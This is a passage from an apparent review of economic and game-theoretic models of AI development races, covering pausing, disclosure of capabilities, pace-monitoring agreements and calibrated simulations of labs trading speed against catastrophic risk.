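In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can only race or stop for good, because rebuilding teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built, but these fall if its rival continues. The risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. In effect, disaster occurs if the leading firm crosses an unknown threshold, which could happen at any step.

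If firms observe each other instantly, they never go beyond the level at which a firm that wrongly assumes its rival is stationary would stop. At that level, the hazard reaches the percentage gain from continuing. Each firm can stop there knowing that the other will follow. The argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the remaining firms to reason the same way.

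In equilibrium, either both firms go to the ceiling, or one stops early and the other continues to some point below the ceiling. An agreement to stop together below the ceiling would not hold, because a firm that sees its rival stop there still gains by going a little further. The leading firm never stops before a monopolist would, because a rival's progress makes the percentage gain from another step at least as large as it would be for a monopolist.

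The ceiling can be dangerously high. In an example from the paper, a firm's profits grow by 0.3 per cent for each 0.01 that it advances, and it also takes customers from a rival it overtakes. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. If customers are moderately sensitive, the formulas imply that a monopolist stops at about 1.9 and that the ceiling is about 3.5. The chance of a disaster before stopping is about 44 per cent for the monopolist and 78 per cent for two firms that go to the ceiling. In one equilibrium, both firms go to the ceiling even though they observe each other perfectly.

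### Late news of a stop

Suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped. During the delay, the rival of a firm that has stopped keeps advancing, so the stopped firm's profits shrink and the hazard continues.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with the same exponential profits as before, but with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1. The hazard exceeds the percentage gain from the start, so the ceiling is zero, and if the firms observed each other instantly, both would stop immediately. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never notices and keeps racing is worth 0.74.

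If a firm expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop, stopping first is worthwhile as long as news arrives faster than

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15

This requirement is weak. A race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, yet the average delay can be as long as 15 units. With a delay that long, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but a joint stop is worth so much more than racing that trying for one is still justified. If news is even slower, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, though there are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

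When news arrives at a rate above ω̄, both firms always stop eventually in this example, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The firm that stops second has advanced further and has a less advanced rival. Economists call such a contest a *war of attrition*. For short delays, the advantage of stopping second is worth about 7.5/ω, since it lasts only until the news arrives. Each unit of time that both firms hold out lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5. So even a firm certain to win would not hold out much longer than 1/ω, the average delay.

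Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version. A firm that stops at once loses at most a fraction, proportional to 1/ω, of the value of a joint stop. While both firms continue, the value of a joint stop shrinks at a rate above some fixed minimum. No firm will wait if it expects to lose more by waiting than by stopping, so the expected wait is also at most proportional to 1/ω. After one firm stops, the other continues until it hears the news, which adds 1/ω on average. The expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is therefore of order 1/ω in every equilibrium.

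"Of order 1/ω" can mean a large multiple of 1/ω. With the numbers above, the general proof applies only to average delays below about 0.055, and even for extremely short delays it allows an expected overshoot of almost 15 times the delay. The result also depends on a rival's progress still harming a firm at high levels of technology. If an advanced firm no longer loses customers when its rival advances, it loses less by holding out, and the proof fails.

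### Doubts about the rival

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. They measure trust by the odds that a firm is rational, p/(1 − p).

When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, rational firms can stop together immediately in one equilibrium or race forever in another. When trust is high, both firms may still race forever, but the probability that two rational firms do so is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds and ℓ̄ is the level at which the high-trust range begins.

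Faster news affects these ranges in two ways. If the firms plan to stop together at an agreed moment, each is tempted to continue until it hears that the other has stopped. Waiting has little downside when news travels quickly, but if both firms wait, neither stops. If one firm is considering stopping first, however, quick news makes it more likely that a rational rival will follow before disaster strikes.

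With the numbers from the previous example and odds of 0.09, a firm that stops while its rival never stops loses about 0.44 compared with racing, under either plan. It accepts this risk only if the benefit multiplied by the odds is larger than the loss.

| Average delay | Benefit of stopping on time in a joint stop | Benefit of stopping first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.11 | Joint stop and endless racing are both equilibria |
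| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | Rational firms stop with some probability in every equilibrium |

As the average delay in news about rivals falls, the joint stop fails at about 2.3, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 0.56. Between these delays, firms learn about rivals too quickly to stop together on trust, but too slowly for stopping first to be worthwhile.

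Faster news about rivals always helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because it exposes a firm that has secretly sped up. But it can hurt in *Racing to Ruin*, where it reveals that a firm has stopped and so rewards whoever waited.

With these numbers, the problem arises only if each firm thinks its rival is about 7 to 12 per cent likely to be rational, which is very pessimistic. But the range depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the discount rate is 0.3, the range is about 57 to 70 per cent, which real companies could plausibly believe.

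The guarantee for high trust can also be weak. At odds of 0.09 and an average delay of 0.5, the upper bound on the probability that two rational firms race forever is 90 per cent. The bound falls below 1 per cent if each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not. So where firms distrust each other, a regulator that improved monitoring slightly might achieve very little or even make matters worse.

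### How much depends on the assumptions

The lag result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers two firms with the same lag. If their lags differed, the firm that kept its systems internal for longer could build the larger lead, so it would be more tempted to cheat. A third firm outside the arrangement would be a bigger problem, because if it raced, it would soon be the most advanced, and the other two could no longer reduce the hazard by pacing. They could punish it by racing, which would hurt its profits but would not deter a firm that had always intended to race.

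Both papers also assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. In the worked example, a firm that estimates the hazard at 0.95 can tolerate a lag almost ten times as long as one that estimates it at 0.6, and a firm that estimates it at 0.45 won't pace at any lag. The most optimistic firm therefore has the greatest influence on whether pacing lasts. Firms unsure of the hazard might also become more optimistic with every year of racing that passed without a disaster.

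Fudenberg and Koh's retaliation argument requires even the highest possible hazard to be below (1 − g)α. If the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs but the hazard rises with distance and eventually exceeds the upper one, they don't establish whether a sufficiently short lag sustains pacing. A firm that discovered cheating late in such a race might find it too dangerous to retaliate.

The assumption about safety progress probably matters most. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing fails at every positive lag if g is 0.4 and survives every lag if g is 0.7. Real firms pay for much of the safety research on their own systems, so they can change g. This could help pacing if one firm's spending on safety let everyone advance faster. It could also undermine pacing, because each firm would prefer its rival to do the spending. And if safety researchers need advanced systems to study, slower development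 might slow the safety threshold as well.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent, so a firm that sees its rival stop knows that the rival has stopped for good. Firms in any real pause would lack this assurance. If firms could restart in secret, learning that a rival had stopped last month would be much less reassuring, and each firm would need continuing evidence that the other was still stopped. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case to future work. In their other model, firms can resume, and whether this undermines restraint depends on the length of the lag.

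In both papers, firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also considered the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. The critical lags are therefore somewhat pessimistic for a company whose leaders would give up profits to avoid a catastrophe.

Capability is also perfectly predictable in these models. A pacing firm's released system is exactly at the safety threshold, so any system above the threshold proves that the firm cheated. In practice, a training run may turn out better than its developers expected. If rivals can't distinguish luck from cheating, a grim trigger will sooner or later start a race between two firms that both kept to the agreement. They could avoid this by waiting for stronger evidence before retaliating, but a cheating firm would then have longer to build its lead, as it would with a longer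 deployment lag.

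## Equilibrium models in which rivals' capability is unknown

In the models discussed so far, a developer that waits long enough learns exactly what its rival had built. In other models of AI races, a developer may never learn its rival's capability. These models compare races where capabilities are secret with races where they are known. In some of them, a disaster becomes more likely when developers know more about one another.

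### A race scored on capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Each developer has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could build a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. Unlike the capability level in earlier sections, c is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The developer chooses only its safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the system first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

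A developer gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival's system works, where η is the developer's *enmity*. If η is 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and if η is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, the developers' capabilities are close together, so cutting corners is more likely to decide the race.

How much safety developers choose depends on what they know. With two developers, the equilibrium levels are as follows, with safety capped at 1.

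- If nobody knows any capability, even their own, both choose μ/(2η).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(1 + η).
- If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/η, where Δ is its lead in capability.

When capabilities are public, the other developer has to choose a safety just below s − Δ to overtake a leader with safety s. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − η)s, so overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is above Δ/η. The leader therefore cannot set its safety above Δ/η without giving the other developer a reason to overtake.

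Making capabilities public makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. Suppose η = 1, μ = 2, and the developers' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If neither developer knows either capability, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses 0.1, and a disaster is 90 per cent likely. If the other developer's capability were instead 0.4, a leader that knew this could choose full safety and still win.

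Averaging over all the capabilities that two developers might have gives these chances of a disaster:

| Enmity (η) | Highest capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When capabilities are private, only weak developers take risks, because a developer's own safety matters only if it wins, and a weak one can hardly win without taking risks. The winner is therefore risky only if both developers are weak, which quickly becomes less likely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the two developers need only be close in capability for the winner to be risky, and the chance of that falls more slowly. This is why making capabilities public is worse at high μ but can be better when μ and enmity are both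 low.

Risk usually rises with the number of developers. With five developers instead of two, at η = 1 and μ = 2, the three risks rise to 60, 67 and 67 per cent. Adding developers does not raise the risk when capability is private and μ is high, because five developers are less likely than two to all be weak.

In this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than having some information, but it is hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that research groups were close to this condition because they knew their resources but not how difficult AI would be to build. A company that has already built several generations of systems knows much more. A disclosure rule would make private information about its capability public, which the table shows can either increase or reduce the danger.

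### When a small lead is not decisive

In that model, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their competitors are two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI, and the expected payoff of state i is

sᵢ · Pᵢ + (1 − η) · sⱼ · (1 − Pᵢ)

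where Pᵢ is its chance of winning:

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−q · (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ)))

The number q is the *decisiveness* of the race. At q = 0, luck alone determines the winner. At q = 6, a lead of 0.1 in the score wins about 65 per cent of the time, and at q = 50 it wins more than 99 per cent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit as q grows without bound.

Less decisive races are generally safer, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by less. Decisiveness, q, also determines whether making capabilities public reduces the danger. For η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when q is above about 6, and safer when it is lower.

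This happens because luck raises safety most in close races. If both capabilities are public and equal, equilibrium safety under these payoffs is 2/(qη), or 1 if that is lower. With η = 0.9, safety is 0 if the higher score always wins, 0.22 at q = 10 and 0.44 at q = 5. If one competitor is 0.5 ahead in capability, the winner's average safety is 0.56, 0.47 and 0.59 in the same three cases, so luck makes much less difference. Making capabilities public is dangerous because of close races, and luck makes those races much safer. When capabilities are private, competitors can't tell a close race from a lopsided one, and weak ones keep cutting corners even when hopelessly behind.

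Making capabilities public doesn't always raise the risk of disaster much, even in a very decisive race. For the same η and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are private or public.

AI's decisiveness could be above or below that threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. A company with more chips has a decisive lead if more chips and known methods are enough to reach the next level of AI, but not if the next level needs a new idea. Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American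 and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. A disclosure rule that makes the early years of a race safer could therefore make its last years more dangerous.

The model's historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues match four races to the four combinations of private or public capability and small or large gaps. Their example of a private race with a large gap is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. According to the model, discovering such a large lead should have calmed the race, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

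Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each competitor then bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. With η = 1, μ = 2 and no luck, two competitors that know nothing about capabilities are completely safe if only the winner's precautions count. If both competitors' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. This version probably fits AI better, because companies that lose a race for the best system still release what they have built.

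### Choosing what to promise and what to reveal

Developers that would be better off not knowing who is ahead could make an agreement before they find out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Every developer pledges a share of its winnings to good causes, and the pledge takes effect only if all of them sign. Losers value the donations too, so winning matters less and developers have less reason to cut back on safety.

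Suppose that η = 1 and μ = 2, that capabilities will be public during the race, and that developers pledge half of the prize to causes they value at half its worth. The pledge reduces the effective enmity from 1 to 2/3 and the average risk from 42 to 30 per cent. Before anyone knows who will lead, each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.35, so they all want to sign the pledge.

Some developers may later regret joining the pledge. In this example, a leader that turns out to be more than 0.75 ahead would prefer to cancel it, because it could be nearly or completely safe without conceding anything. Leads that large occur in about two races out of five. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw once they know everyone's capabilities, and that this knowledge often makes joining more attractive. How often a leader wants to withdraw depends on the terms of the pledge.

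All these models also fix in advance who knows what, whereas real developers can publish, hide and spy. Keeping the whole field ignorant is difficult because strong developers may want to show their strength. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) examines a similar problem with an attacker, a defender and an AI adviser that knows whether the defender is strong. If the defender is strong, the adviser wants to prove it, because the attacker will then stay away. An attacker that hears nothing can therefore conclude that the defender is weak. The defender would do better if the adviser could credibly commit to silence before learning whether the defender is strong. Similarly, once the strongest AI developers publish their results, rivals may take another developer's secrecy as a sign of weakness.

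### Warnings that a rival may not believe

Developers can also have private evidence about danger. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two competing labs each have their own warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

A rival may suspect that a lab's warning of danger is a trick to slow it down. Suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that the lab's system gives a warning in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the rival trusts the lab, a reported warning should raise its estimate of the danger from 20 to 69 per cent. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the lab would report a warning whatever its system showed, the same report should raise the estimate only to 30 per cent.

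A lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning seem more severe can undermine trust in all the evidence it shares. The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself, presumably because a lie would soon come out. If a lab far ahead of the others is the first to see a danger, it may therefore have the most trouble convincing them.

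Labs may not act even on credible evidence. The paper describes a *hysteresis trap*, in which labs fear losing their position so much that they will act only when the risk is very high. Hysteresis means that an outcome depends on where the process started, as it did for developers deciding whether to leap.

A small example shows how two labs could get stuck. Each lab's position is worth 1 if they are level and neither runs the project, and 0.8 if both run it. If only one runs it, that lab falls behind and its position is worth 0.4, while its rival's is worth 1.1. A disaster reduces both positions to zero. The probability of a disaster is p if neither lab runs the project, p/2 if one does, and zero if both do.

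Both labs gain from a joint project once the risk, p, is above 0.2, but a lab that expects its rival to carry on as before will start the project only if p is above 0.75. If both are already running it, neither will abandon it unless p falls below about 0.55. A shared, fully believed warning of a 60 per cent risk would therefore keep an existing project going but would not make the labs start one. Without the project, each lab would get a payoff of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

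A limited disaster might not end the deadlock either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, and concludes that such a "warning shot" hardly reduces the pressure to deploy first. It can even speed up the race if each developer has more confidence in itself than in its rival. A warning shot would help if it led governments or developers to change the payoffs, for instance through liability rules or a windfall clause.

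### Where a rival stands and whether it has changed course

Disclosure can tell a developer how capable its rival is, and it can also let the developer learn sooner that the rival has changed course. The race models above cover only the first effect. Capability never changes in them, so an old report is as useful as a new one. Delay does matter in Fudenberg and Koh, where earlier news exposes cheating sooner but can also reward a firm for waiting until its rival stops.

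The United States twice learned too late that a rival had decided not to race. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, points out that Germany decided against an all-out atomic bomb project in 1942 and the Soviet Union against a missile build-up in 1958, while the United States kept racing both. An accurate count of Soviet missiles in 1957 would have shown the Americans their rival's capability at the time, but not the decision against a build-up, which the Soviet leadership had yet to make.

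A regulator might speed up news of changes in a developer's pace without revealing capabilities. An outside evaluator could promptly report whether each developer had kept to an agreed pace, but not how advanced its systems were. That would make secret racing harder without telling two close rivals how close they are. A one-time public ranking, by contrast, would reveal who was near the front but would not show later changes.

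Each developer chooses only once in these models, so they cannot show whether safety levels would settle, how long that would take, or what effect an information lag would have. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might reach the equilibrium by each reducing safety a little in response to the others, but do not model this process.

With the model's payoffs, the developers may never stop adjusting their safety levels. Suppose both capabilities are public, η = 1 and one developer is 0.2 ahead. They take turns choosing safety levels in multiples of 0.1, and the leader wins ties. Both start at full safety. The weaker developer cuts its safety to 0.7 to take first place, the leader cuts to 0.9 to regain it, the weaker one goes to 0.6, and so on until the leader reaches 0.3. At that point the weaker developer could win only with a system certain to cause a disaster, so it gives up.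 It then loses nothing by restoring its precautions, and if it does, the leader can restore its own without losing the lead, and the undercutting starts again. If the race ended at a random point in this cycle, the winner's safety would average about 0.5, whereas the equilibrium formula gives the leader a safety of 0.2.

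## Calibrated and simulated models of AI competition

Most models that assign numerical values to the prizes, risks and computing power in AI competition compute an equilibrium. Few show how developers adjust to one another, and hardly any assume that developers receive information late.

### Three labs and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) computes an equilibrium among three labs in a *takeoff period*. The period starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and keeps that share until it finishes. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers.

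Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the amount in research only doubles the pace. The systems at the end of the period also make research ten times as fast as those at the start. A lab that puts half of its computing power into research finishes in 18 months. At a research share of x, the number of months T follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 · √(0.5/x)

Halving the share to 25 per cent delays the finish by only about four months, because a slower lab does the later work with more chips.

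A disaster at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. The risk comes from both using a capable system and training a stronger one. Safety research lowers both risks by about 8 per cent a month, so waiting helps, but it also keeps each system in use for longer. Gan calls the net effect the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the hazard accumulated over the whole period. A fall of 0.01 in that total raises a lab's expected payoff by about 1 per cent.

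If no disaster happens, each lab keeps a stake, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times that stake. The odds of winning depend only on the differences between finishing dates, not on shares of total effort as in the contest discussed earlier. If one lab finishes a year before two rivals that tie with each other, it wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

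Suppose one of three labs is considering whether to finish a month later. The delay would reduce only that lab's third of the industry's risk, so the lab would get a third of the benefit it would get if all three delayed by a month. Waiting would also lower its payoff by 0.25 per cent through discounting and 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning. The lab therefore delays only if the benefit of all three delaying is at least three times 2.75 per cent of its payoff, or about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule delayed all three labs together, their odds of winning would not change and each would get the full benefit. They would then accept another month of delay for a benefit as small as 0.25 per cent.

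In general, n racing labs stop slowing down when the value of a month falls to

n·r + (n − 1)·κ·π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could keep. Each extra month of delay lowers the risk by less than the one before, so the labs' high threshold makes them stop slowing down early.

| Case | Research share | Months | Chance of disaster |
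|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| A lottery decides who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The other rows are the model's results.

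The contest for the prize explains 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but 39 per cent if each lab is first made to count all the risk it adds. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the risk it creates gives three times as much weight to everything else.

### Whether rivals follow

When one lab slows down a little, its rivals' chances of winning rise, which affects their incentives in two ways. For a rival whose chance is below one half, a further lead now adds more to that chance. But the rival also expects to be richer, so it has more to lose in a disaster. If p is its chance of winning, a month's lead raises its payoff in proportion to

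prize · p(1 − p) / (stake + prize · p)

This expression peaks where stake · (1 − 2p) = prize · p². With n level labs, p is 1/n, so the expression falls as p rises if

prize / stake > n(n − 2)

When one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too if the ratio of the prize to the stake is above a threshold, and research shares are then strategic complements. If the ratio is below the threshold, the rivals speed up, and the shares are strategic substitutes. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. Two labs therefore follow each other for any positive prize, but five do so only if the prize is worth more than 15 times the stake.

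Gan's main case has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a slight change by one lab has no effect on the others. A large change in either direction makes them slow down, because the expression is already at its peak. When one lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent. It would have fallen to 61 per cent without the rivals' cuts, so those cuts account for only about four points of the fall. One lab's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

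Gan's stopping condition shows how labs would behave near the equilibrium if they revised their plans in response to one another, though Gan does not model this adjustment. Suppose the shares are complements and all of a lab's rivals slow down. If the lab slowed down as much as they did, its odds would return to their old level, but a further month of delay would be worth less than before, so it slows down less than they do. The total reaction B therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the labs settle at the equilibrium no matter how old their information is.

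With substitutes, that argument doesn't apply, and B could in principle fall below −1. But a rough calculation from Gan's figures puts B at about −0.2 for three labs whose prize equals their stake. B is zero in the main case and about 0.25 for two labs with a ratio of 3. All of these values are well inside the range where convergence occurs however long the lag. Research shares, unlike capability, can fall again, so the ratchet does not apply to them directly.

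This changes if takeoff is short, because the same total risk is concentrated in fewer months, which makes hurrying through them more attractive. With a takeoff of nine months, the value of a month rises until the research share reaches 16 per cent and falls after that. A lab whose rivals all choose 50 per cent does best by either almost stopping or racing at the 95 per cent limit. Its payoff has two peaks, so its best response can jump between them. Gan finds that 50 per cent cannot be an equilibrium for any takeoff shorter than about 13 months. If κ keeps its original value, all three labs race at the limit and finish a nine-month takeoff in seven months.

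### Safety rules and publication

Labs in the model also respond to safety rules. If every lab must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but the share used for research rises from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the rule allows. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it can make development safer, but each lab still gains about as much from going faster as it would without the accord.

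If the labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. They would all work from the same findings and finish together, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would bring the finish closer for the whole industry and raise the industry's risk in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh time against danger as the whole industry would, and the average research share would fall to 0.06 per cent.

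This result depends on a assumption that seems hard to defend, namely that the shared frontier advances at a pace set by the average of the labs' research. Three labs that pool their findings therefore move no faster than one lab working alone. If pooling kept labs from duplicating work, openness would also speed up research.

A release lag brings back part of the contest, because a lab that makes a discovery keeps its head start until it publishes. Gan does not calculate how large that part is. With the original κ, a full three-month head start would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 1.25, and a six-month one by 1.57. The deployment lag that hides cheating in Fudenberg and Koh would restore the reward for being first in Gan's model, even if everyone knew about it. Research that labs never publish would do the same. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever the labs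 published.

### How far to trust the 69 months

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates. The research share under the common rule is about 800 times smaller than in the race, but research at a given moment is only 29 times slower because the model assumes that progress scales with the square root of chips. It also assumes that computing power keeps doubling for almost six years, growing nearly 3,000-fold. The 69-month figure depends on both assumptions holding far outside anyone's experience.

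The assumption of constant research shares also matters, because it means a lab in the model can't react to a rival's lead halfway through, or wait at one level of capability and hurry through the next. Real labs would have good reason to change pace, since three-quarters of the risk at full speed falls in the last three months.

The direction of the main result is more robust than its size. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 per cent, with a takeoff of about 48 months. But if the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest, so the contest is not needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the chance given a full-speed takeoff should be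 higher than these general estimates.

The value of waiting also depends on safety research continuing to improve safety each month. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### The number of labs

In Gan's main version, each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into research, and the chance of disaster is 53 per cent. With four or five, each goes to the 95 per cent limit, and the chance of disaster is 81 per cent. This version divides a given industry risk among the labs, so when there are more of them, each takes into account a smaller share of the risk it adds.

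If each new lab instead brings its own risk, labs stop slowing down when a month is worth 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Beyond three labs, each races a little less because the prize is a smaller part of what they could all keep. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more labs could cause a disaster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with fixed total resources, in which each firm divides its share between speed and safety. In equilibrium, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect building artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good, because each would suffer from a rival's disaster even if it did not race.

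Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it has opposite effects on the danger above and below that critical number. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, and competitors should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution. Gan's condition makes that slowdown less certain, because with four or five labs the prize would have to be very large compared with the stake.

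One of the three economists, Polborn (2025), had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the race less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines whether that level is an equilibrium. A regulator therefore can't assume that fewer labs means less risk without knowing how the labs share resources and danger.

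### A follower catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates how capability changes over time, but not how rivals respond to each other. A follower country starts six months behind a leader and always develops at full speed. Each month it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, and makes further progress through its own research. Learning from the leader supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but this contribution shrinks with the gap and could never close it alone. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

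Suppose both countries agree to pause. Their computing power keeps growing, so the later a follower secretly resumes, the faster it would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. The leader would then have less time to discover the breach and respond, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

Gan then computes an equilibrium at a single review date. An agreement is possible if each country gains at least as much from the pause as it pays for the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In the example, this requires a warning of at least 6.9 months, which is available until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, they can sustain an agreement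 until month 25.5.

Any delay in responding uses up part of the warning time. A rough calculation with the same figures suggests that a two-month delay would end the agreement around month 11 instead of month 18.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for this agreement to hold even on the first day.

The same simulation shows why a leader that slows down alone may increase the danger. When the leader caps its own monthly risk, its development becomes safer, but the risk for the world rises because the follower can catch up late in takeoff, when both have highly capable systems.

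### Repeated choices and release dates

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, labs choose once. In *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft, two labs choose their training again each period after seeing the gap between them. If the labs start level and can take small enough steps, they cannot both stay idle in a single period, because the gain from a small step is proportional to its size while the cost is proportional to its square. The draft proves that equilibria exist for the repeated game but reports no calibrated results, and neither lab receives information late.

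Work on release dates is less developed. In the unreviewed preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) argues that a compulsory wait between announcing a system and releasing it backfires, because firms announce earlier and stop improving their systems sooner. This doesn't follow from the model's equations, in which an equal wait for both firms multiplies every payoff by the same factor and so leaves the best announcement date unchanged. The equilibrium Qi proposes, in which both firms release together, also fails, because either firm would gain by letting the other go first and releasing a better system later.

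*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) computes how long a lab should give defenders early access to a new system before attackers can use it too. The lab in the model anticipates how both groups will respond, but it has no rival developer.

### Developers that copy success

The Anh Han and co-authors model developers that tend to copy more successful rivals instead of calculating a best response. In *To regulate or not* (2019), pairs of developers race over many rounds, and each chooses between safe and unsafe development. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs for one round. A safe developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s. They share the market in proportion to speed, so at s = 1.5 the unsafe developer gets 60 per cent of it. According to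 *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the first to finish also takes a final prize, which equally fast developers split.

A small example shows how copying differs from best response. It leaves out the market income, sets s to 1.5, and assumes that an unsafe developer loses everything with probability 0.7. If the prize is worth 1 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

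| Developer's choice | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.45 | 0.225 |

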